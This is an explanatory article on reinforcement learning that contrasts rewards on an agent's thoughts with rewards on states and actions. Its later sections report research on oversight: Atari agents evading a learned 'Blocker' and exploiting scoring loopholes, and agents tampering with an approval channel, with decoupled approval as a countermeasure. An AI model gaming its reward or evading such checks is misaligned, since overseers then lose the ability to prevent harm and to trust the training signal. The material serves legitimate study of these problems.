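# Rewards on Thoughts and Rewards on States and Actions in Reinforcement Learning

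## What a reward function is and how the question arose

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The agent receives only a score after each action, whereas in supervised learning every training example comes with the right answer. The training algorithm uses these scores to determine which behaviour to keep. Programmers have used reinforcement learning to train robot controllers, programs that play board games and video games, and, more recently, large language models.

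The reward function is the rule that produces the number. In almost all work in the field, its inputs are the agent's situation and the action the agent takes there. An agent that thinks of a brilliant move but plays a different one gets no reward for thinking of it. Some researchers think that animal brains reward thoughts as well as actions, which raises the question of what a machine would learn if its reward function did the same.

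### The parts of a reinforcement learner

A small game can show the parts. Five squares in a row are numbered 1 to 5, and the agent moves a piece that starts on square 2. Square 1 holds a coin worth 1 point, and square 5 holds a chest worth 10. Picking up either ends the game.

The *state* is the situation the environment is in, here the number of the square under the piece. An *action* is what the agent does in that state, here moving left or right. The agent observes the state and acts, the environment returns a new state and a reward, and the agent acts again. The agent picks its actions by a rule called its *policy*, which Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. For example, moving right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1 on every square is a policy for the game, though not the best one.

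Researchers usually formalize all this as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a *reward function*. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the textbook form of the reward function, $R: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \mathbb{R}$, which assigns one real number to each pair of a state and an action. In the game, $R(4, \text{right}) = 10$, $R(2, \text{left}) = 1$, and every other pair gives 0. When an action's outcome is random, Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) averages the reward over the possible next states. If the board were slippery and the piece reached the chest only eight times out of ten, $R(4, \text{right})$ would be 8.

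The agent's aim is a high total over the whole game, so the quantity that matters is the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given step on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going left from square 2 gives a return of 1, and going right three times gives $0 + 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the chest is worth only 0.9, so the coin is the better choice. Murphy interprets the discount as an assumption about how long the game will last, with a gamma of 0.9 meaning a one-in-ten chance that it ends at each step.

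A *value function* is the agent's learned estimate of the return it can expect from each state. For an agent that always goes right, the correct values are 10 on square 4, 9 on square 3 and 8.1 on square 2.

Some agents have only this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls them model-free, meaning that they learn the best action for each state directly from interaction. In the game, such an agent tries moving left and right until it learns to repeat the moves that led to the chest. Other agents also learn a *world model*, which predicts what each action leads to, such as "right from square 3 leads to square 4". A *planner* uses the world model to test actions before taking them. One simple planner, known as model-predictive control, generates many random sequences of moves, runs each through the world model, and picks the one with the highest predicted return. It plays only the first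 move of that sequence, then repeats the process from the new state. On square 2, it would find "right, right, right" and play one "right".

Before it moves, a model-based agent predicts squares it has not visited and compares sequences of moves, most of which it will never play. Under the ordinary definition, the reward depends only on the agent's current square and the move it makes, not on any of this computation.

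### Reward, value and loss

Newcomers to reinforcement learning, and some experienced people, confuse the reward, the value and the loss. Training reinforces whatever earns reward. The value is the future reward the agent expects. The loss is the number the optimiser reduces by adjusting the network.

Reward and value are the easier pair to separate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the reward signal as an immediate measure of performance and the value function as performance in the long run, and adds that an effective agent chooses actions by their value. Moving right from square 3 earns a reward of 0, but it is the correct move because square 4 has a value of 10. The game's designer set the reward for the chest at 10, and it stays at 10 however badly the agent plays. The agent's value estimates start as guesses, which it corrects through experience.

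Training makes that correction by minimising a loss. *MARFT* (2025) describes a standard loss for value networks, based on the Bellman error. This error is the gap between the estimate for a state and its target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose that early in training the network gives square 3 a value of 2 and square 4 a value of 5. The agent moves right from 3 to 4 and receives 0. The target for square 3 is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, so the error is 2.5 and the loss, which is the error squared, is 6.25. The optimiser then adjusts the network slightly to bring its estimate for square 3 closer to 4.5.

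This kind of loss measures how far off an agent's estimates are, so an agent can have a low loss and still play badly. An agent that always takes the coin, and has learned to expect exactly 1 point for it, has a loss of zero and a poor return.

Agents that adjust their policy directly use a different loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability of the move they made, multiplied by the return that followed. Minimising this loss makes moves followed by high returns more likely. The reward appears in the loss, but only as a multiplier. The optimiser can use the 10 without the rule that produced it, and it has no formula for the chest that it could differentiate with respect to the network's parameters.

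A network's *weights* are its stored parameters, which are the same for every input. They typically start out random, as Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* notes, and training adjusts them. *Activations* are the values that the network's units take on a particular input, so they form one pattern when the piece is on square 2 and another when it is on square 4. *Regularisation* is a term that the designer adds to the loss to penalise some property of the network, such as large weights or large activations. Two networks that play the game equally well can then have different losses because one has larger weights or activations.

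Regularisation therefore acts on the network's internals without going through the reward. The optimiser can calculate how each weight contributes to the penalty and shrink that weight directly, without the agent having to try actions and see what reward they bring.

### What counts as a thought

"Thought" is a loose word for a program, and nothing in what follows depends on whether machines think in any richer sense. A thought here is any internal quantity of the agent that a reward function might take as an input. There are five kinds, and the little game can illustrate most of them:

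- An imagined outcome, which is something the world model predicts, such as the piece standing on square 5 with the chest open.
- A plan, which is a course of action the agent has selected and not yet carried out, such as "right, right, right".
- A belief. When the agent cannot see the whole state it has to keep an estimate of the hidden part, and in Murphy's notation the belief state is a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. If the chest is sometimes empty, the agent might hold a belief of 0.7 that it is full.
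- A step of written reasoning, the text that a language model produces on the way to its answer.
- An activation, or a pattern of them, whether or not anyone knows what it stands for.

Weights are not on the list. Like activations, they are inside the agent, but they do not vary with the situation, so they cannot be what the agent is thinking at a particular moment.

Written reasoning can be classed as either action or thought. When engineers apply reinforcement learning to a language model, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each new token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) sets out. A line of reasoning is therefore a string of actions, and a reward based on it is an ordinary reward. It still counts as thought here because the model writes it to arrive at something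 else, much as the planner runs through moves to choose one.

A reward is a reward on thoughts if it depends at least partly on any of these, and a reward on behaviour if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world.

### The exchange under the post on salt-starved rats

The contrast got its present wording in a comment thread. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 19 November, Steven Byrnes (2020) tried to explain how rats that had only ever found very salty water disgusting could seek it out the moment they felt short of salt. He claimed that no standard learning algorithm would do this. Adam Gleave, a machine learning researcher, agreed that a typical model-free agent would fail but thought a model-based one should succeed. He argued that it would learn what brings the salty water and that, once it lacked salt, its planner would calculate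 that salty water now has a positive reward.

Byrnes asked how the planner could conclude that. An agent learning a video game cannot see the source code that calculates the score. It has only a record of past scores. In the five-square game, suppose that the chest subtracts 10 points when it rains, and that the agent has only played in dry weather. On the first rainy day, a planner that can consult the rules will turn left, but one that has learned to predict rewards from past games may well go right.

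Gleave accepted the point for planners without access to the reward function, but said that most model-based algorithms he had seen assume such access. Byrnes replied with two DeepMind programs as examples. AlphaZero can evaluate the true reward in any hypothetical position, while MuZero, as he understood it, has to learn the reward function from the rewards it has observed. So both designs exist, and Byrnes added a clarification to his post. He still doubted that a brain could work like AlphaZero, because its true reward would depend on pain receptors, hormones and whole brain regions, and it is hard to see how an animal could compute all that for a situation it only imagines.

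Byrnes wrote that reward functions in machine learning usually take in states and actions and leave out "thoughts". He suggested instead that a brain can also give reward for things the animal is only imagining, planning or thinking about. An agent of this sort on square 2 could receive some reward for forming the plan to fetch the chest, before the piece had moved.

He immediately added that one could still call it a normal Markov decision process, with having thoughts and having ideas counted as part of the state and action space. He thought only that most people in machine learning would not normally picture it that way. The difference therefore depends on where designers draw the line around the agent, and drawing it elsewhere is also mathematically valid.

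Gleave agreed that the proposal was quite different from ordinary reinforcement learning. The closest thing he could think of was regularisation terms that depend on weights or, occasionally, activations, which he called "very crude" compared with what Byrnes had in mind.

Another candidate in the same thread was a system for Atari video games that Byrnes had found. Gleave explained that it first learns a world model and then trains a policy inside it with a model-free algorithm. The reward in such a system depends on imagined states and actions, which stand in for real ones. The agent gets no reward for the imagining itself, although it can look as if it does.

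These were quick comments and should be weighed as such. Byrnes said he did not know the deep reinforcement learning literature closely, and Gleave was naming what came to mind. Byrnes has since marked his post, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, as deprecated, with a note at the top that it contains "lots of mistakes and confusions", but he kept the distinction and sharpened it. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on externally visible actions, behaviour or the state of the world, after the school of psychology that declined to discuss thoughts and feelings. He says almost every reward function in the literature is behaviorist, including those used on language models, with exceptions such as rewards for curiosity. In a later post, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he complains that people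 still think too narrowly about what reward functions can look like.

Neither man addressed a difficulty with Gleave's comparison, which is that regularisation is normally part of the loss, while Byrnes was talking about the reward. A penalty on activations does apply to the agent's internals, which is presumably why Gleave thought of it. But it acts on the network directly, whereas a reward strengthens or weakens whatever the agent happened to do or, in Byrnes's version, think. How much this difference matters depends on two questions the thread left open: what an agent would learn from a reward on its thoughts that it would not learn from a reward on its behaviour, and how close the methods people actually use, from weight penalties to rewards on written reasoning, come to rewarding thoughts.

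## Why rewards are defined on states and actions

The mathematics allows a reward on thoughts, since thoughts could count as part of the state, as Byrnes conceded. The textbook form $R(s, a)$ comes from decisions about where the agent ends and what a task is, and there are good reasons for most of those decisions.

### Where the agent ends

The standard account is in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. A robot's motors, linkages and sensors are therefore part of the environment, because the agent can only send commands and see what happens. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control rather than its knowledge, so an agent may know the exact formula for its reward and still face a hard problem, just as a person can understand how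 a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

The reward computation has to lie outside the boundary because it defines the task. In the five-square game, an agent that could set its own reward to 1,000 would have no reason to fetch the chest. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* applies the same rule to goals, which must be outside the agent's direct control. Thoughts fit this rule poorly. If a designer rewards the plan "right, right, right", the agent can earn the reward at any time by forming the plan, without going near the chest.

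Sutton and Barto also advise designers to use the reward to communicate what they want, not how to get it. A chess program should earn reward only for winning. If it also earned reward for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. A reward for thinking in a certain way looks like a reward for capturing pieces. But the advice has limits. In one of the chapter's own examples, a robot arm loses a little reward for jerky movement because its designer wants smooth motion as well as objects in the right place. Someone who cares how an agent reaches its decisions could defend a reward on thoughts in the same way.

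### What the Bellman equation needs

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate values, and they rely on the Bellman equation to do it:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_\pi(s') \Big]$$

The value of a square is the reward expected from the next move plus the discounted value of wherever that move leads. Take the policy that moves right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, and keep $\gamma = 0.9$. The equation then gives one line for each square:

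$$v(2) = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.81\, v(3)$$
$$v(3) = 0.09\, v(2) + 0.81\, v(4)$$
$$v(4) = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.09\, v(3)$$

The three equations in three unknowns have one solution, about 7.0, 8.5 and 9.8. Sutton and Barto note that, in general, the value function is the unique solution of its Bellman equation.

For this to work, the state and the action must determine the expected reward. Suppose the agent earned an extra point whenever it was imagining the chest. The value of square 3 would then depend on what the agent was imagining when it got there, so no single number could be correct for it.

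The reward rule also has to stay the same during training. If the chest drops from 10 points to 5, an agent that always goes right should value square 2 at 4.05, and its old estimate of 8.1 is wrong until it relearns. Learning algorithms can cope with some drift of this kind, since an agent's values change anyway as its policy improves. But changing the rule, unlike changing the policy, also makes the rewards the agent recorded in earlier games misleading.

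### One task for many agents

A researcher can run a model-free program and a planner on the five-square game, ask a person to play it too, and compare the three scores. Sutton and Barto propose more generally that, whatever an agent's senses, memory and control apparatus, its learning problem can be reduced to three signals: actions, states and rewards. They add that these signals may not be enough to represent every learning problem usefully.

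A reward on thoughts lacks this generality. A bonus for forming the plan "right, right, right" can't apply to a model-free agent, because it forms no plans. A bonus for activating a particular unit rewards something different in every network.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, think the convenience has had a downside for the field. They call its habit of modelling environments and neglecting agents the "environment spotlight". Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no agreed model of an agent. A popular algorithm such as Q-learning is only one instance of an agent, and the field struggles even to define the difference between model-based and model-free agents precisely. They call the prevailing view "behaviourist" and want to balance it rather than reject it.

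The position paper has no experiments and does not propose rewarding thoughts, but it points to a practical obstacle to doing so. Without an agreed model of an agent, there is no agreed list of thoughts that a general-purpose reward function could take as input.

### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* leaves open whether this is true, because the answer depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

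In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. They work out the exact conditions under which some reward function ranks policies in the same order as the preference.

Four of the conditions are the classic axioms of expected utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The preference must compare any two lotteries (completeness), and if it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it must rank A at least as high as C (transitivity). Whatever two lotteries have in common must not affect how they rank against each other (independence). If one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good as it (continuity). A preference that meets these axioms has a utility $u$, and one can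 define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened to the agent.

To get a reward that reads only the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Roughly, putting the same step in front of two histories must shrink the difference between them by a factor that depends on that step alone. For example, if one history is worth 10 and another 1, putting an uneventful step before each makes them worth 9 and 0.9, and the difference falls from 9 to 8.1. With all five axioms in place, utility takes the familiar form

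$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

where $t$ is the first step and $h$, in this formula only, is the rest of the history.

Abel and colleagues doubt that every worthwhile goal meets these axioms. Completeness rules out values that cannot be compared, and some philosophers think happiness and justice are such values. Independence rules out some reasonable attitudes to risk. These are objections to expressing a goal as one number, and they apply whether that number depends on thoughts or on states and actions.

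The reward hypothesis is a reason to use a single number as the reward, but not a reason to leave thoughts out of it. The theorem's axioms cover sequences of steps of any kind, and Bowling and colleagues use this freedom to handle a designer whose experiences differ from the agent's. A designer who can read the agent's activations could include those readings in each step. If the designer's preferences over such sequences still satisfied the five axioms, some reward function on thoughts would capture them.

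### Rewards made inside the organism

In the usual picture, a "critic" in the outside world gives the agent its reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made an early objection to this picture, calling it "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to relate it to animals, because an animal's own body generates its reward signals, for example in the dopamine system. They therefore split the environment into an external and an internal part and put the critic in the internal part, which makes all rewards internal.

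Singh, Lewis and Barto tested such rewards with an agent that lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each time step on which the agent is not hungry adds one point to its fitness, a stand-in for reproductive success. Drinking adds no points, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn from them for 75,000 steps. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1.0 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone gave a hungry agent less reward when it was also thirsty, although the fitness measure does not include thirst.

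Hunger and thirst are inside the organism, but they are not thoughts. The agent cannot decide to stop being thirsty. It has to find water and drink, so thirst is on the environment's side of Sutton and Barto's boundary. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper by Singh, Lewis, Jonathan Sorg and colleagues, states that these refinements "do not materially change the RL framework".

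The longer paper goes further by allowing the reward to depend on the whole history, which its internal environment summarizes as the agent's state. Such a reward function could take something like a memory as input. It would still be an ordinary reward function as long as learning did not alter the mechanism that produced the memory.

### Putting thoughts into the state

That suggests rewards on thoughts don't need a new theory, because any internal quantity $h$ that the reward depends on can be added to the state. Sutton and Barto expressly allow states that are "entirely mental or subjective", such as being unsure where an object is, and actions that consist of choosing what to think about.

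The reply is correct for an agent whose weights no longer change. We can replace the state $s$ with the pair $(s, h)$ and let the reward be $r(s, h, a)$. In the five-square game, "on square 3, imagining the chest" and "on square 3, imagining nothing" become two states with two values, and the Bellman equation has a unique solution again. The pair must contain enough to predict the next pair, so $h$ must include any memory that influences the agent's later thoughts. In the worst case, we can put the entire history into the state.

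*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) uses an enlarged state of this sort. In its "thought MDP", the agent has ordinary actions, which change the environment, and thought actions, which change only a separate thought state and cannot produce reward. The paper proves that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. If the agent thinks for $k$ steps before it acts, its return is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so it would do better to take the same action immediately. On square 2, one step of thought would reduce a return of 8.1 to 7.29. The proof applies to policies that are already optimal, which select the right action without thinking. It does not show that thinking is useless to an agent that is still learning.

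If each thought action earns a bonus $b$, thinking once before going right is worth the delay when $b + 7.29 > 8.1$, or $b > 0.81$. But an agent that thinks forever collects $b + 0.9b + 0.81b + \dots = 10b$, which also exceeds 8.1 when $b > 0.81$. Any bonus large enough to make the agent think once is therefore large enough to make it think forever and never fetch the chest. We can find this flaw using the ordinary theory of decision processes, which is one reason to enlarge the state.

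The problem is that the internal quantity is the output of a function, $h = f_\theta(\text{history})$, and training changes the network's weights $\theta$. Suppose a certain unit is active only when the piece is on square 4, next to the chest, and the designer adds its activation to the reward. After more training, the same unit may also be active on square 2, where the piece starts. The function $r(s, h, a)$ has not changed, but it now gives the agent extra reward for standing at the start. This cannot happen with an ordinary reward, because changing the agent's weights cannot turn square 2 into square 4.

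Under Sutton and Barto's rule, $h$ does not belong in the environment because training can change how the agent computes it. One can write $(s, h)$ as a state, but the agent still computes the $h$ part.

### The gradient with a thought in the reward

The effect on learning shows up in the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so that the expected return rises fastest. The quantity to maximise is

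$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, h_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad h_t = f_\theta(\text{history}_t)$$

where $\text{history}_t$ is everything the agent has observed and done up to its choice of $a_t$. Let $\tau$ be one complete game, $P_\theta(\tau)$ its probability and $R_\theta(\tau)$ its discounted sum of rewards. Then

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R_\theta(\tau)$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the weights influence only $P_\theta$: they make some games more likely than others, but the score for a given game is fixed. Here they influence $R_\theta$ too, because the same moves can come with different activations. The product rule gives

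$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau R_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla P_\theta(\tau) + \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla R_\theta(\tau)$$

The sum on the right is already an average over games. Writing out $R_\theta$ turns it into the *direct term*:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta\, r(s_t, f_\theta(\text{history}_t), a_t)\Big]$$

The sum on the left takes a little more work. Since $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$, it is also an average over games, namely $\mathbb{E}[R_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)]$. The probability of a game is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's part does not depend on the weights, so only the policy's part survives:

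$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R_\theta(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ is short for the probability of $a_t$ given the history. This expression still multiplies each action by the rewards for the whole game, including those that came before it. The earlier rewards cancel out. For any given history, the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$ over the possible actions is $\sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a)$. This equals the gradient of 1, which is zero, so anything settled before step $t$ contributes nothing on average. What remains are the rewards from step $t$ on, which add up to $\gamma^t G_t$. The result is the *behaviour term*:

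$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t)\, G_t\Big]$$

The full gradient is the behaviour term plus the direct term. When the reward depends only on states and actions, $\nabla_\theta r$ is zero, so the direct term vanishes and the full gradient is the ordinary policy gradient.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) proved the general version, which covers any mixture of random and deterministic calculations. The first part of its gradient goes through the probabilities of random choices, and the second goes through chains of differentiable functions from the weights to the score. Following the first part reinforces whichever random choices happened to lead to good results (*Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, 2019).

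To calculate the behaviour term, the training algorithm needs only the number that the reward function returned, as Schulman and colleagues point out, so the function itself can be unknown or discontinuous. To calculate the direct term, the algorithm needs the slope of the reward with respect to $h$ and the slope of $h$ with respect to the weights. If the designer passes $h$ through a yes-or-no threshold, the reward's slope is zero almost everywhere and the direct term provides no training signal. However, the behaviour term is usually noisier to estimate than the direct term.

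Schulman and colleagues say that a randomly sampled action "blocks" the path of derivatives from the weights to the reward. The tokens of a language model's written reasoning are sampled actions, so a separate scorer that reads only the text contributes only to the behaviour term. For other random thoughts, the split between terms can depend on how the designer writes down the model. For instance, an activation drawn from a normal distribution can be treated as a random choice or as a differentiable mean plus external noise. Both treatments give the same gradient on average, but it appears in different terms.

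### Which terms to keep

A designer who wants to use an internal score does not have to follow the full gradient. There are three options:

- Keep only the behaviour term. The algorithm treats the score as a constant, as if it had come from the environment, and the agent learns to act in ways that bring high scores.
- Keep only the direct term. The score stays out of the return and goes into the loss, as a penalty or a bonus. The ordinary reward still trains the agent's behaviour, while the score acts on the network.
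- Keep both, which is the true gradient of $J$.

The game with the added activation shows how much these differ. The activation is $w = 1$ on square 4, where the unit should be active, and $b = 0$ on square 2, where it should not be. To keep the sums short, suppose the agent makes a single choice, on square 2. With probability 0.5 it goes right and then always continues to the chest. Otherwise it goes left and takes the coin. A parameter $u$ controls the probability of going right through the logistic function, so a higher $u$ means going right more often.

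Going right returns $0.81 \times (10 + 1) = 8.91$, and going left returns 1. If the return includes the score, the gradient for $u$ is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (8.91 - 1) = 1.98$. Without the score, going right returns 8.1 and the gradient is 1.78. The direct term for $b$ is 1 because every game starts on square 2. The direct term for $w$ is $0.5 \times 0.81 = 0.41$ because only half the games reach square 4, two steps later.

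| Terms kept for the internal score | Push on going right ($u$) | Push on the unit at square 2 ($b$) | Push on the unit at square 4 ($w$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 1.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct only | 1.78 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Both | 1.98 | 1 | 0.41 |

With the behaviour term alone, the unit does not change and the agent has slightly more reason to go to square 4, as the designer intended. The direct term instead changes the unit, raising the activation on square 2 more than twice as fast as on square 4. A higher $b$ increases the reward for both moves equally, so it raises the agent's total reward without giving it more reason to go right.

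The example is simple because $u$, $b$ and $w$ are separate parameters. In a real network, the weights that choose the move usually also help to compute the activation $h$, so an update meant only to change behaviour will change $h$ too. Treating the score as a constant removes the gradient that directly alters the thought, but it does not prevent the thought from changing through these shared weights.

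## Rewarding a plan instead of an act

Many agents already attach numbers to the plans they consider, so it can look as if they earn rewards for planning. Mostly they don't. Suppose an agent that runs errands considers stealing the goods it is supposed to buy. "Rewarding the imagined theft" could then mean any of four things:

- The agent's planner predicts how much reward the theft would bring and uses the number to choose between stealing and paying.
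- The training algorithm runs the policy inside a world model, where a predicted reward for an imagined theft reinforces stealing.
- The agent proposes the theft, an overseer gives the proposal a reward or a penalty, and the theft never happens.
- The agent gets a reward or a penalty for having formed the plan to steal, whatever it does afterwards.

Only the last case is a full reward on thoughts. In the others, the score is still for an action, even though that action is imaginary or never carried out.

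### Scores that a planner uses to choose

AlphaZero and MuZero, the two DeepMind programs that Byrnes and Gleave discussed, both choose moves by searching through simulated continuations. The rewards in those simulations come from a different source in each program.

AlphaZero searches with a simulator of the game's rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that the simulator supplies the position after each simulated move, the legal moves, and the result when a simulated game ends. A checkmate that AlphaZero finds in its search is therefore a real checkmate. But most positions in the search don't end the game, and for those even AlphaZero relies on a neural network's learned estimate of their value.

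MuZero has no rulebook to search with. It has three learned functions instead. One turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers that need not resemble the board. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The last estimates the value of a hidden state and the probability of each next move. To score an imagined sequence of $l$ moves, the search adds the predicted rewards to the estimated value at the end:

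$$\hat{G} = \hat{r}_1 + \gamma \hat{r}_2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} \hat{r}_l + \gamma^l \hat{v}_l$$

In the five-square game, an accurate MuZero that simulates two moves to the right from square 2 estimates a return of $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$.

MuZero does not receive the rewards it predicts. Suppose it wrongly predicts 12 points for the coin on square 1, then goes left and receives 1 point. The return is 1, the squared error of the prediction is $(12 - 1)^2 = 121$, and the optimiser lowers the prediction. If MuZero had been rewarded for what it imagined, it would have received 12 points, and training would have strengthened the mistake.

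Imagined outcomes do influence MuZero's policy, because the search uses them to form preferences among moves, and training adjusts the network's own move probabilities to match those preferences. This makes the network more likely to choose the moves that the search favoured, but it doesn't reinforce the activity of imagining them.

Although MuZero had to learn the rules that AlphaZero could consult, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, its learned model still worked well in searches of ten seconds per move, even though the searches during training took about a tenth of a second. MuZero also beat the best previous model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. Longer searches helped less in Atari than in Go, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less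 accurate.

The difference matters more in situations that the agent has never met, such as the first rainy day in the five-square game.

### Training in imagination

Some agents train their policy inside the world model, like the Atari system that Gleave explained to Byrnes. The best-known are the Dreamer agents of Danijar Hafner and colleagues. The policy acts in short simulated sequences, and the training algorithm reinforces actions that lead to high predicted reward. An agent might simulate leaving square 2 a thousand times for every time it really moves the piece.

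If the world model is accurate, the agent learns the same thing from an imagined theft with a predicted reward of 3 as it would from a real theft with a reward of 3, but without having to act in the environment.

However, the predicted reward depends on a network's weights, so the gradient of expected return could have a direct term as well as a behaviour term. If the optimiser could adjust the world model to increase predicted reward, the model would learn to predict chests on every square. Dreamer avoids this by holding the world model fixed while it trains the policy. The world model has a separate loss, which falls only when its predictions become more accurate.

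The policy can still exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly places a chest on square 1, the policy will learn to go left and keep doing so until real experience corrects the model. This is still a mistake about the outside world, because the agent has learned to act on a false prediction and gains nothing from having the prediction itself.

### Proposals that nobody carries out

A penalty for an action that never happens sounds more like a penalty for a thought. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) uses such penalties because an ordinary model-free agent learns that an action is disastrous only by trying it or something similar. That is unacceptable if the action is driving into a pedestrian.

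In their scheme, human intervention reinforcement learning, a person sees the state and the agent's proposed action at each step, before the action reaches the environment. If the action would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe action to the environment instead and replaces the reward with a penalty. The person's decisions are also used to train a "Blocker", a classifier that imitates them. After about four and a half hours the person leaves, and the Blocker takes over permanently.

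Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on three Atari games, each with an outcome they defined as catastrophic. The agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner. Agents without oversight had more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Agents with the scheme had none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the scheme reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

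They also trained agents that received the penalty without the blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole game, yet these agents never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. The researchers traced the problem in Pong to forgetting. Once an agent learns to avoid the bottom of the screen, it stops receiving the penalty, and further training overwrites what it learned. The agent with blocking attempted about 0.012 catastrophes per game during normal training. The attempts stopped when the researchers switched learning off and made the agent always choose its most probable action.

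An early Blocker for Road Runner failed in a different way. Agents in this game can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, where points are easier to get. The Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not recognise the danger there. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

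Human time is the main obstacle to using the scheme more widely. The time required is the time per label multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong this was $0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120$, or about four and a half hours. If an agent was already careful, it might attempt a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, and labeling would then take about 110 days. A later method, RLIF, makes more use of each interruption. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a robotics paper, explains that RLIF treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward, so the person's corrections need not be close to optimal.

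The overseer penalises the proposed move, not the plan behind it. Because the overseer can see that the Pong agent is about to move down but not why, two agents that propose the same move in the same state receive the same penalty. If we treat the proposal as the action and the game together with its overseer as the environment, the arrangement is an ordinary Markov decision process.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses unexecuted actions to solve a different problem, in which an agent learns from a supervisor's approval but can tamper with the channel that carries it. Suppose the agent can work, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 5 points to the next approval the agent receives. In ordinary training, the agent receives 5 for pressing the button and 1 for working, so pressing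 the button is reinforced.

Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one of them, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. Training then reinforces or weakens only $k$. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the true approval and $c$ is whatever tampering adds, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(k)\big]$$

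The last factor is zero, for the same reason that earlier rewards drop out of the behaviour term, so the effect of the tampering cancels on average. If the agent is equally likely to work or press the button, a question about working earns an average of $1 + 2.5 = 3.5$ and a question about the button earns an average of $0 + 2.5 = 2.5$. The button adds 2.5 to both, so training favours work by 1 point, as it should.

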